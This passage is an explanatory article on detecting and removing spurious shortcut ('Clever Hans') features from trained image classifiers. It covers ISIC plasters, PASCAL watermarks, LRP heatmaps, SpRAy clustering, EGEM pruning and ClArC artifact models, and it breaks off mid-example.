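# Removing spurious shortcut features from trained classifiers by estimating artifact models

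## What a Clever Hans feature is and why it is hard to remove

An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled to assign each new picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Some of the labelled pictures contain things that have nothing to do with the class but tend to appear with it. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), for example, publishes photographs of skin lesions that researchers use to train classifiers to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured plaster beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a network on 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images from this collection and found that it had learned to treat the plaster as a sign of a benign lesion.

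A rule that classifies every lesion with a plaster as benign and every other lesion as malignant gets all the malignant images right and about half of the benign ones, an average of 75% over the two classes, without taking the skin into account. But if a patient with a melanoma happens to wear a plaster, the rule classifies the melanoma as benign. The problem has also persisted since 2019. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses the ISIC plasters as a test case, with a newer network, EfficientNet-B4.

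Several methods estimate how such a feature changes an image or the network's internal activations, then use the estimate to make a trained classifier ignore the feature. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020; published in *Information Fusion* in 2022) introduced the central family of these methods, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in the body language of the people around it.

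The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection long used as a benchmark, carry a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that a classifier had learned to treat the tag as a stronger indicator of "horse" than the animal. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge overlooked this for many years. Test scores did not reveal the problem because the test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures.

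### Layers, logits and groups

A neural-network classifier is a chain of layers, $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, called activations. The pixels make up the input space, and the activations of a chosen layer make up a feature space. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

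Training adjusts the weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs, until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. Fine-tuning continues training from the weights of an already trained network, often with the early layers kept fixed. Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014 that had already been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Anders and colleagues also obtained most of their results on VGG-16.

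A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a plaster affects a classifier's predictions, so researchers split the data into groups. The samples in a group share a class label and an artifact label, which marks whether a sample contains the unwanted feature. Skin lesion images form four groups, benign or malignant, with or without a plaster. The plaster-only rule classifies every benign image with a plaster correctly and every benign image without one wrongly. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports ISIC accuracy for each group and notes that standard networks lose accuracy specifically on benign images without a plaster. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. ISIC has no malignant images with a plaster, so a test on the original photographs cannot measure the error in that group, which matters most to a patient.

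### Relevance heatmaps

To find out what a network relies on for one picture, researchers compute a relevance heatmap, a map of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the method that Anders and colleagues use. It starts from the logit of the class in question, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes, and hands that number back through the network layer by layer. The basic rule is

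$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the lower layer contributed to it (its activation times the connecting weight). Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to the contributions it received.

Suppose the logit for "benign" is 10. One unit, which responds to plasters, contributes 6, and two others, which respond to the lesion, contribute 2 each. These units receive relevances of 6, 2 and 2. If the plaster unit has an activation of 2, of which 1.5 came from one pixel and 0.5 from another, its relevance of 6 splits into 4.5 and 1.5, and the total is still 10. The conservation rule is that the sum of the relevances stays the same from layer to layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that this is exact only without bias terms, the constants that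 layers add to their weighted sums.

The basic rule is unstable where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator becomes small. Anders and colleagues therefore use variants of it at different depths. In the middle layers, they replace each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, where $\gamma \ge 0$, which favours positive contributions.

A heatmap that highlights a plaster is good evidence that the classifier used it, but it covers only one image and doesn't show whether the plaster is a legitimate reason for the prediction. Heatmaps can also be manipulated. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered networks to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing their predictions.

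### The definition

A Clever Hans feature is a feature that the classifier uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but that is not a valid reason for the label. The artifact is the particular Clever Hans feature that someone wants to remove.

The definition agrees with the formal one in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which starts from a task and the input features relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, even if the feature matches the label perfectly across the dataset. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

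A network does not always learn a feature that is present and predictive in its training data. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a small network. They then coloured every image in the test set. Some networks barely lost accuracy, so the colouring had produced hardly any Clever Hans feature in them. Others had learned a strong one, and their accuracy fell as low as 10%, which is what a network would get by always answering with the same digit.

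Networks learn such features because training rewards whatever lowers the error. According to the survey, this favours a shortcut when it is simpler to learn than the relevant features or less noisy. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), which repeated the horse example with a different kind of model, notes that nothing available to the model indicates that a feature which works well in training will be unwanted later.

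This also makes a Clever Hans feature hard to tell from a valid correlated one. An irregular lesion border, like the plaster, correlates with one of the classes. A dermatologist accepts the border as a reason for a diagnosis and rejects the plaster, but that judgement comes from outside the data.

A backdoor trigger is easier to separate from valid features than an artifact is. An attacker puts a small mark on pictures of several classes, changes their labels to a target class such as "airplane", and adds them to the training data. In a picture of a frog labeled "airplane", only the mark supports the label, so the network must learn to give it more weight than the frog. An artifact appears in correctly labeled pictures, alongside valid features that support the same label, so its effect on the output is usually much weaker. The 2024 survey reasonably classifies triggers as spurious correlations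 introduced on purpose, but that classification leaves out this difference, which matters most for detection.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the network misclassify it. Anders and colleagues describe the alteration as having no effect on other inputs. A Clever Hans feature such as a plaster, by contrast, can shift the prediction for any lesion.

### A hard case: swimming trunks

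Anders and colleagues searched an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 for Clever Hans features using Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps. They formed 32 clusters for the class "swimming trunks". The two that stood out most contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The third contained male upper bodies, which they judged to be a Clever Hans feature because a bare torso often appears with swimming trunks but should not indicate them.

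Torsos predict the label, and the network evidently uses them, since the clusters come from relevance. But they may not fit the definition of a Clever Hans feature, because they may be a valid feature. The survey distinguishes correlations that arise from how the data was collected, like the one with plasters, from correlations that also exist in the world. The correlation between torsos and trunks is of the second kind, because men on beaches wear trunks whether or not their photos are in ImageNet.

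Whether the torso is a spurious feature depends on what the classifier is for. In a program that searches holiday photographs, a torso is decent evidence, and removing it would probably reduce accuracy for no benefit. In a program that sorts a shop's product pictures, the same feature causes errors, because many of the pictures show a garment on a plain background. In the survey's bird example, the water behind a duck is spurious if the task is to recognise the kind of bird from its body. If the task is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious. Rieger and colleagues say that the right reasons for a prediction depend entirely on the practitioner who deploys the model. Anders and colleagues are right to call the torso spurious if "swimming trunks" means the garment, but nothing in the ImageNet labels requires that reading.

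Dermatologists draw on the skin around some lesions, and these marks may correlate with severity. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test that adds four purple dots to synthetic skin images and measures the change in the log-probability of "malignant". Unlike a plaster, such a mark may carry real information, namely that a doctor was worried, but a classifier meant to give an independent second opinion should still ignore it.

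### Why outlier detection misses it

Backdoors and artifacts both leave a recurring mark in the training data, so a detector built for one might also work on the other. Anders and colleagues tested this on two modified copies of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one copy, they put a grey 3×3-pixel patch on 25% of the "airplane" images and left the labels unchanged. In the other, they put the patch on 10% of all images and changed the labels of those images to "airplane".

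The detector came from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For all images with a given label it takes the activations $a(x_i)$ at some layer, subtracts their mean $\hat a$, and finds the direction $v$ along which they vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i)-\hat a)\cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

and the highest scores mark the suspects. Anders and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random patched image scores higher than a random clean one. For the backdoor the AUC was 1.0, a perfect ranking. For the Clever Hans patch it was barely above 0.5, no better than shuffling the images.

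A patched frog labeled "airplane" differs from real airplanes in almost every way, and the network amplifies the patch because nothing else in the image supports the label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why images with a trigger form a dominant outlier direction. The activations of a patched airplane, by contrast, contain all the usual airplane features plus a small shift, and the direction of greatest variation reflects other differences among airplanes.

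Tran and colleagues prove a condition that makes this more precise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of contaminated images under a label, and let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of both the clean and the contaminated activations in every direction. The two populations are separable if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. At a share of 5% that comes to $120\sigma^2$, and at 25% only $24\sigma^2$. A larger share makes detection easier, so the failure on CIFAR-10, where a quarter of the airplanes had the patch, can hardly be due to scarcity. The means were presumably too close together. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so this is a guide to the result and no proof of it.)

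The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from its two numbers. The network had two convolutional and two dense layers, trained for five passes through the data, and reached 49.1% accuracy on clean validation images in the Clever Hans setting. Anders and colleagues report no test of whether it used the patch. If it did not, the patch was never a Clever Hans feature, and an AUC near 0.5 is unsurprising. The number of patched images also differs between the two settings. On the full training set, 25% of the airplanes is 1,250 images, while 10% of all images is 5,000. The argument about correct labels seems sound to me, but a fair test would use equal numbers of patched images and confirm that the network depends on the patch.

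### Deleting the affected images

Tran and colleagues remove the suspect images and retrain from scratch. Against a backdoor, this does almost no harm, since the deleted images had wrong labels anyway. On CIFAR-10, with a larger ResNet-type network, it brought the misclassification rate for images with the trigger to within 1% of the rate for a network trained without the attack.

Deleting the affected images is the obvious remedy for an artifact too, and sometimes it is good enough. Rieger and colleagues tried it on the skin lesions and measured F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On test images without plasters, VGG-16 scored 0.56 after training on everything and 0.59 after training without the plaster images. Their own method, which keeps all the images and penalises the network for giving importance to the plaster, scored 0.61. These are averages over three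 runs with standard deviations below 0.012, so the penalty did only slightly better than deletion. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* later found the penalty less effective than expected, using a different network and metric.

ISIC has so many benign images that deleting half of them still leaves more than 9,000, about four times the number of malignant ones. Deletion does more harm when data are scarce, because every deleted image also contains valid features of its class. If nearly all images of a class contain the artifact, deletion removes nearly the whole class. Anders and colleagues mention the reverse option of discarding the images without the artifact when those are the minority. Retraining a network can also take weeks, which makes correcting the existing one attractive even when enough images remain.

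ClArC keeps the images and the trained network, and works in three steps. The first is to find the artifact and label the samples that contain it. The second is to model the artifact by estimating a function that adds it to a sample or removes it. The third is to remove the artifact's influence, either by fine-tuning the network on samples with the artifact added by that function, or by inserting the function into the network as an extra layer that suppresses the artifact. Anders and colleagues used the extra layer for the plasters.

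## Finding the artifact and labelling the samples that contain it

ClArC estimates how an artifact changes an image by comparing samples that contain it with samples that don't, so someone has to label each sample for the artifact before removal can start. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls detecting shortcuts a crucial prerequisite because many mitigation techniques only work on known ones.

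Labelling samples that contain a known artifact is tedious but simple. For example, a person can sort photographs of skin lesions by whether a plaster is visible. Finding an artifact that nobody has noticed is harder. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, too many to look through, and looking wouldn't show which recurring features the classifier uses. Heatmaps do show this, but only for one image at a time.

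### Clustering the heatmaps of a class

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* introduced in 2019, groups the heatmaps of a class by similarity. If a network recognises most horses by the animal and some by a copyright tag, the heatmaps should fall into two groups, one with relevance on the body and one in a corner of the picture. A person then only has to look at a few images from each group.

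The procedure first computes a heatmap for every image of one class, using that class's logit. It then links each heatmap to the few most similar to it. The links form a neighbour graph, stored as a matrix $A$ in which $A_{ij}$ is positive if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and zero otherwise.

From $A$ comes the graph Laplacian. Let $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$ be the total weight of the links of heatmap $i$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these totals. Then

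$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} .$$

For any vector $u$ that gives each heatmap a number,

$$u^\top L_{\text{sym}}\, u = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\left(\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{u_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2 .$$

The sum is small when neighbouring heatmaps have nearly the same number, apart from the scaling by $\sqrt{d_i}$. The eigenvectors of $L_{\text{sym}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the unit-length vectors that minimise this sum, each orthogonal to those before it.

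Suppose that 80 horse heatmaps highlight the body, 20 highlight the tag, and no link connects the two groups. A vector can then have one scaled value on the 80 and a different one on the 20 while the sum stays at zero, so two eigenvalues are zero. If a few links do connect the groups, the second eigenvalue rises slightly. The third is much larger as long as each group is well connected internally. This jump is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is an estimate of the number of clusters.

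SpRAy keeps the $q$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, the spectral embedding. Row $i$ of $\Phi$ is the position of heatmap $i$ in a $q$-dimensional space, where similar heatmaps lie close together. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then divides the rows into clusters.

In the 2019 version, a person compared the eigengaps of the classes by eye, which was feasible for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for ImageNet.

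### The separability score

Anders and colleagues replaced the reading by eye with a score, $\tau$, that ranks the classes for inspection. It comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard way to measure how far apart groups of points lie relative to their spread. For a division of the embedding into $K$ clusters with means $\mu_k$, and an overall mean $\mu$, the scatter within and between clusters is

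$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top .$$

The analysis finds the directions that maximize the ratio of between-cluster scatter to within-cluster scatter. The ratio along these directions gives the separability $R$ of the clustering.

Suppose one cluster contains one-dimensional heatmaps at −0.1 and 0.1, and another contains heatmaps at 0.9 and 1.1. The within-cluster scatter is 0.04 and the between-cluster scatter is 0.5, a ratio of 12.5. If the second cluster's heatmaps are at 0.1 and 0.3 instead, the ratio falls to 0.5. The between-cluster sum counts each cluster once, whatever its size, so a small cluster of watermarked images can raise the ratio if it lies far from the rest.

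Nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, so $\tau$ is the average of $R$ over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C) .$$

To find which cluster is responsible for a high score, Anders and colleagues left out one cluster at a time and recomputed $\tau$. The cluster whose removal lowers $\tau$ the most is the first to inspect.

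### Testing the score

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on their ten coloured-MNIST networks, where they knew which images (20% of one digit) contained the artifact. They ran SpRAy with 4 neighbours, 2 eigenvectors and 2 clusters, and kept the heatmaps for the red, green and blue channels separate, although researchers often sum them for display. The artifact covers the same pixels as the digit, so summing the channels would have hidden it.

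The score was high for classes 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except class 1, the network's accuracy fell below 30% on a poisoned validation set, in which every image had the artifact's colour. Clean and coloured images lay at opposite ends of the embedding. For classes 2 and 4, the score was low, and the networks had barely learned the colour, if at all.

The score $\tau$ was close to zero for the digit 8, so it missed the artifact, even though that network often misclassified coloured digits as 8. For the digit 1, $\tau$ was high, but colour affected the network's predictions comparatively little. This may be because $\tau$ measures whether heatmaps differ, not whether the difference changes the prediction. A network can assign some relevance to colour while the digit's shape still determines the prediction. The test conditions were also favourable, since each class contained exactly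 two kinds of image and the clustering used exactly two clusters.

ImageNet had no list of true artifacts, so Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by $\tau$ for VGG-16 and inspected 103 of them by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 picked at random. They decided whether each class contained a likely Clever Hans feature by comparing its images with ImageNet's description of the class, a judgement they call subjective. They then computed the AUC separately for each of the three sets. The AUC here is the probability that a class with such a feature has a higher $\tau$ than a class without one.

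The AUC was high among the top 20 and close to chance in the other two sets. Anders and colleagues conclude that a large $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but that a small one does not rule it out. The result for the random classes suggests more caution, because these classes had scores of all sizes and a score that ranked classes well in general should have done better than chance on them. Anders and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of Clever Hans features in that set, which does make an AUC unreliable. Still, the experiment supports using $\tau$ to choose a few classes to inspect first, but hardly supports using it to measure how badly a class is affected.

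### What a high or low score means

A high $\tau$ shows that the heatmaps of a class form distinct groups, and an artifact is only one possible cause. "Laptop" ranked high because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures, all renderings of the same computer from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. Anders and colleagues count this as a Clever Hans feature. But in "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most contained good examples of the garment. A class whose objects come in two very different shapes could also get a high score without any artifact.

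A class can also have a low $\tau$ despite containing an artifact, as the coloured 8 showed. If nearly every image in the class has the same watermark, there is no contrasting group of heatmaps to separate theirs from. The score can also vary with the layer at which the heatmaps are taken, so an artifact missed in pixel-level heatmaps may be easy to see in those from a deeper layer.

A person therefore has to look at the clusters and decide which ones show artifacts. Anders and colleagues found a cluster of images with the same watermark in the "garbage truck" class, and a cluster of mannequins with high relevance on their heads in the "stole" class. The "carton" class had two artifacts, a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of the image and another in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin-letter watermark also appears in other classes.

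Once someone accepts a cluster as an artifact, its images get the artifact label "yes" and all others get "no". These labels can be wrong even if the cluster is a real artifact. Clustering compares what the network relied on, so an image that has the watermark but was recognised mainly by its cardboard boxes may end up in a different cluster and be labelled clean. SpRAy's labels are also poor when very few images contain the artifact. The artifact model then learns from a "clean" group that includes images with the artifact.

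### Discovery without artifact labels

Some newer methods work without artifact labels and look for the artifact inside the network. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, point out that methods which cluster heatmaps often need manual checking and don't provide a direction in feature space to suppress. Their method needs a trained network and a separate set of images with ordinary class labels, which they call the audit set.

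For each class $y$, they cut small patches from the images that the network assigns to the class and record the patches' activations in a late layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the matrix of activations as

$$A_y \approx U_y W_y^\top ,$$

where no entry of $U_y$ or $W_y$ is negative. Each column of $W_y$ is a concept, a direction in feature space that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as feathers or waves. The entries of $U_y$ give the amount of each concept in each patch. Because nothing can be negative, a concept can only add to the activations.

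The next step uses the network's mistakes. For a misclassified image with activations $a$, the method leaves the weights alone and moves the activations a step in the direction that reduces the error,

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L ,$$

where $L$ is the training loss for the correct label and $d$ is the step size. It then checks which concepts are present before and after the step.

Researchers made the Waterbirds benchmark by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. If the network mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the water probably caused the error, because little about the bird itself would explain it. The step then tends to remove the water concept. If the network mistakes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, the step tends to add the water concept. A concept for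 the bird's own features should change less, because a waterbird has those features even when the network misclassifies it.

The bias score of concept $k$ is the average of two numbers,

$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac12\left(E_{\text{FN}}^{y,k} + E_{\text{FP}}^{y,k}\right).$$

The first is the net share in which the step switches the concept on, among members of the class that the classifier missed. The second is the net share in which the step switches the concept off, among images wrongly assigned to the class. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if its score exceeds 0.55. They then subtract these concepts from each new image's activations and rescale the result to the activations' original length, without retraining.

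Suppressing the selected concepts in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%, so the choice of concepts mattered. However, the researchers used the known backgrounds to choose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold of 0.55, which a user with an unknown artifact could not do.

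CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is a fairer test in that respect, because Vitry and colleagues reused the Waterbirds settings. The task was to recognise blond hair, which was correlated with being a woman in the training data. Worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. Random suppression gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the advantage over random suppression is much less certain here. The concepts they found also matched the gender labels only weakly, and one seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. Gender shows in many parts of a face, so a method that works with small patches cannot easily capture it as a single concept.

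On coloured MNIST, where the artifact is simplest, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%, 15.0% or 30.4%, depending on how colours and digits were paired in the audit set. Random suppression did worse each time, so the method had found relevant directions, but Vitry and colleagues suspect that removing them also removed information about the digit's shape. Group labels still give a large advantage. They cite accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, although the Waterbirds figure is for the larger ResNet-50.

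*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors called tokens. The sequence can be any length, so the network can classify an image even after the patches that contain the artifact have been deleted.

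To find those patches, the method averages each image's last-layer tokens and divides the images into two clusters with k-means. It takes the 20 images nearest the centre of each cluster and finds the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster. A language model that accepts images describes the patches, and a second language model condenses the descriptions into phrases such as "Chinese writing". A person can then decide which cluster shows an artifact.

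In their experiments, Kuhn and colleagues use a formula to choose the cluster that contains the artifact. It favours a cluster in which almost all images belong to one class and the network is confidently right about those images but confidently wrong about the few from the other class. Plasters should fit this pattern, because most images with one are benign and the network wrongly classifies the rest as benign too. For a new image, a nearest-neighbour classifier compares each patch with the examples already found and marks the patches to delete. Finally, the method retrains the network's last layer on the images without those patches.

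They tested this on a ViT-B/16, using skin lesions with plasters, knee radiographs with an added hospital tag, and ImageNet cartons with Chinese watermarks. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test data | Original network | Patches deleted | Patches deleted and last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 |
| Knee radiographs | 37.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Cartons | 69.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

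Average accuracy over the groups also rose on all three. The method deleted at least one patch from 89.6% of the skin lesion images with a plaster and from 5.0% of those without. The worst group among these images consists of malignant lesions onto which the researchers had pasted plasters.

People could also identify the artifact from the generated descriptions. Fifty participants who read them without seeing any images did so with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 51.3% expected from guessing.

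These tests suit the method because each has two classes and one compact artifact that appears in a large share of one class, which a division into two clusters is likely to find. On CelebA, the patches showed clothing colours, jewellery and neckties instead of gender. Kuhn and colleagues also found that their transformer reached over 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without correction. The gains on that benchmark with a ResNet-18 may therefore be weak evidence about newer networks.

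*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng et al., 2025) also searches a trained network's feature space for shortcuts without group labels, then retrains the network to be invariant to them. Whether the network should ignore a given shortcut still depends on the task, as it did with the bare torsos in "swimming trunks".

### Artifacts that nobody finds

All of these methods need images that contain the artifact. Someone who downloads a trained network may have none, because the training data are private and the few images at hand are clean. Every heatmap then looks reasonable, and ClArC has no examples from which to estimate the artifact. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, address this case with Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM). It weakens the parts of the network that contribute little to predictions on the clean images,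 on the assumption that an unseen artifact may act through them.

The starting point is the relevance that passes between unit $i$ in one layer and unit $j$ in the next. In a simple form it is $R_{ij} = a_i w_{ij} d_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the connecting weight, and $d_j$ a factor that depends on the layers above. EGEM chooses a new weight $w$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i w\, d_j - a_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j)^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(w\, d_j)^2\big] ,$$

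with averages taken over the clean images. The first term keeps the explanations of these images as they were. The second penalises any response to unit $i$, whether or not the clean images activate it. Let $m_i$ be the average of $a_i^2$ over the clean images. Setting the derivative to zero, and assuming that $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, gives

$$w = \frac{m_i}{m_i+\lambda}\; w_{ij}^{\text{old}} .$$

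With $\lambda = 1$, a unit whose squared activation averages 9 on the clean images keeps 90% of its weight. A unit that responds to watermarks keeps only about 1%, because its squared activation averages 0.01 on these images, which have no watermarks. A watermark in a later image will still activate this unit, but little of the signal will reach the next layer.

The rule fails when the same unit responds to both the artifact and a valid feature. A variant, PCA-EGEM, therefore scales principal components instead of individual units. These components are directions ordered by how much the clean images' activations vary along them. PCA-EGEM dampens the directions along which the activations hardly vary, even if every unit is in use.

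Linhardt and colleagues tested EGEM and PCA-EGEM with up to 700 clean images per class. On MNIST, they had marked 70% of the eights with three pixels in a corner, and the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test image had the mark. After either method, accuracy was virtually the same on marked and clean images. On ISIC skin lesions, with VGG-16, PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on images with a pasted plaster by more than 10 percentage points, though a gap remained. Retraining the whole network on the clean images made almost no difference to that accuracy, because the plaster never appeared in them and so training did not penalize the network for relying on it.

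PCA-EGEM also works on text. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to 25% of the positive film reviews in a training set and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. PCA-EGEM raised this to 88.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%.

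This loss on clean data is typical, and the user has to decide how much to accept without being able to measure the benefit, since that would require samples with the artifact. In most of their experiments, Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest dampening that reduced validation accuracy by at most 5%. They recommend a limit between 1% and 5%. Accepting the loss may bring no benefit. For the grey frame around ImageNet's mountain bikes, no method improved VGG-16's accuracy on framed images, possibly because the frame had little effect to begin with.

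EGEM also cannot distinguish an artifact from a valid feature that is rare in the clean images. A small set of clean images covers fewer valid features, so accuracy on clean data tends to fall further. On CelebA, Linhardt and colleagues used 200 images of blond people and 200 of others, all with relevance mainly on the hair. After PCA-EGEM, the network recognized more blond people among men and people wearing neckties, groups in which it had previously missed many. It recognized fewer among people with hats and in blurred photographs, where the hair is hard to see and the network had relied on weaker clues.

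## What an artifact model is and how it is estimated

Once the samples have artifact labels, ClArC can estimate an artifact model, a function that changes a sample. A forward artifact model, $h^+$, adds the artifact, for example by turning a photograph of a bare lesion into one with a plaster beside it, and a backward artifact model, $h^-$, removes the artifact. The same formulas apply whether the sample $x$ lies in input space or feature space.

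Anders and colleagues treat each sample as a mixture of concepts, such as skin, lesion and plaster. An ideal artifact model changes the amount of one concept and leaves the others alone. Whether a backward model can remove an artifact this way depends on how the concepts mix. A half-transparent watermark brightens the pixels under it, and someone who knows the watermark can work out their original values. An opaque watermark replaces the pixels, so two photographs that differ only under the mark become identical, and no function can restore both. Adding an opaque mark is easier because it requires only a copy of the mark. A backward model can fill the gap with plausible pixels, but they may be wrong. For example, it may fill in healthy skin where the mark covered the edge of a melanoma.

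### The objective and its degenerate solution

Hardly anyone photographs the same lesion with and without a plaster, so the estimate has to compare two collections of different images. Let $X^-$ be the clean samples and $X^+$ the samples with the artifact. (One equation in the preprint by Anders and colleagues swaps these labels.) The forward model minimises the average squared distance between a clean sample after the change and a sample that really contains the artifact:

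$$\min_{h^+}\; \mathbb{E}_{x^-\in X^-,\; x^+\in X^+}\,\big\|h^+(x^-)-x^+\big\|^2 .$$

The backward model minimises the same expression with the two collections exchanged.

This objective is not enough to determine a useful model. The argument is not taken from Anders and colleagues, but it is short. Fix one clean sample $x^-$ and let $\mu^+$ be the mean of the samples with the artifact. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\big\|h^+(x^-)-x^+\big\|^2 = \big\|h^+(x^-)-\mu^+\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\big\|x^+-\mu^+\big\|^2 .$$

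The last term doesn't depend on $h^+$, and the one before it is zero if $h^+(x^-)=\mu^+$. This holds for every clean sample, so a function that can take any form minimises the objective by mapping them all to $\mu^+$, the mean of the samples with the artifact. Every clean lesion photograph would become the same blurred average of all the plaster photographs. The unrestricted backward model is just as useless, because it replaces every plaster photograph with the average clean one.

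Suppose two clean images have brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the artifact adds 0.3, giving 0.5 and 0.9. The correct forward model, which adds 0.3, has squared errors of 0, 0.16, 0.16 and 0 over the four possible pairings of a clean image with an artifact image, an average of 0.08. A model that always returns 0.7 has a squared error of 0.04 for every pairing. Its loss is half as large even though it erases the difference between the two images, so a lower loss does not indicate a better artifact model.

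With true pairs, where each clean image is compared only with its own version containing the artifact, adding 0.3 would have no error and the constant answer would still have an error of 0.04. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) could produce such pairs for FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-rendered birds, by rendering the same scene with and without a green box. For photographs, making pairs requires a way to add the artifact to an image, which is already a forward model in input space.

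Without pairs, the function's assumed form has to prevent the collapse. Anders and colleagues give three forms: an additive shift, a pixel blend and an affine map.

### An additive shift

The simplest assumption is that the artifact adds the same vector to every sample, $h^+(x)=x+\delta$. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

$$\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^- ,$$

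the difference between the mean of the samples with the artifact and the mean $\mu^-$ of the clean samples. The backward model subtracts $\delta$.

For example, a classifier might have only two activations, the first responding to the artifact and the second to valid features. The classifier adds them to get a score, and a positive score means class A.

| Sample | Activations | Score | Prediction |
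|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, clean | (0, 1) | 1 | A |
| Class A, with artifact | (2, 1) | 3 | A |
| Class B, clean | (0, −1) | −1 | B |
| Class B, with artifact | (2, −1) | 1 | A (wrong) |

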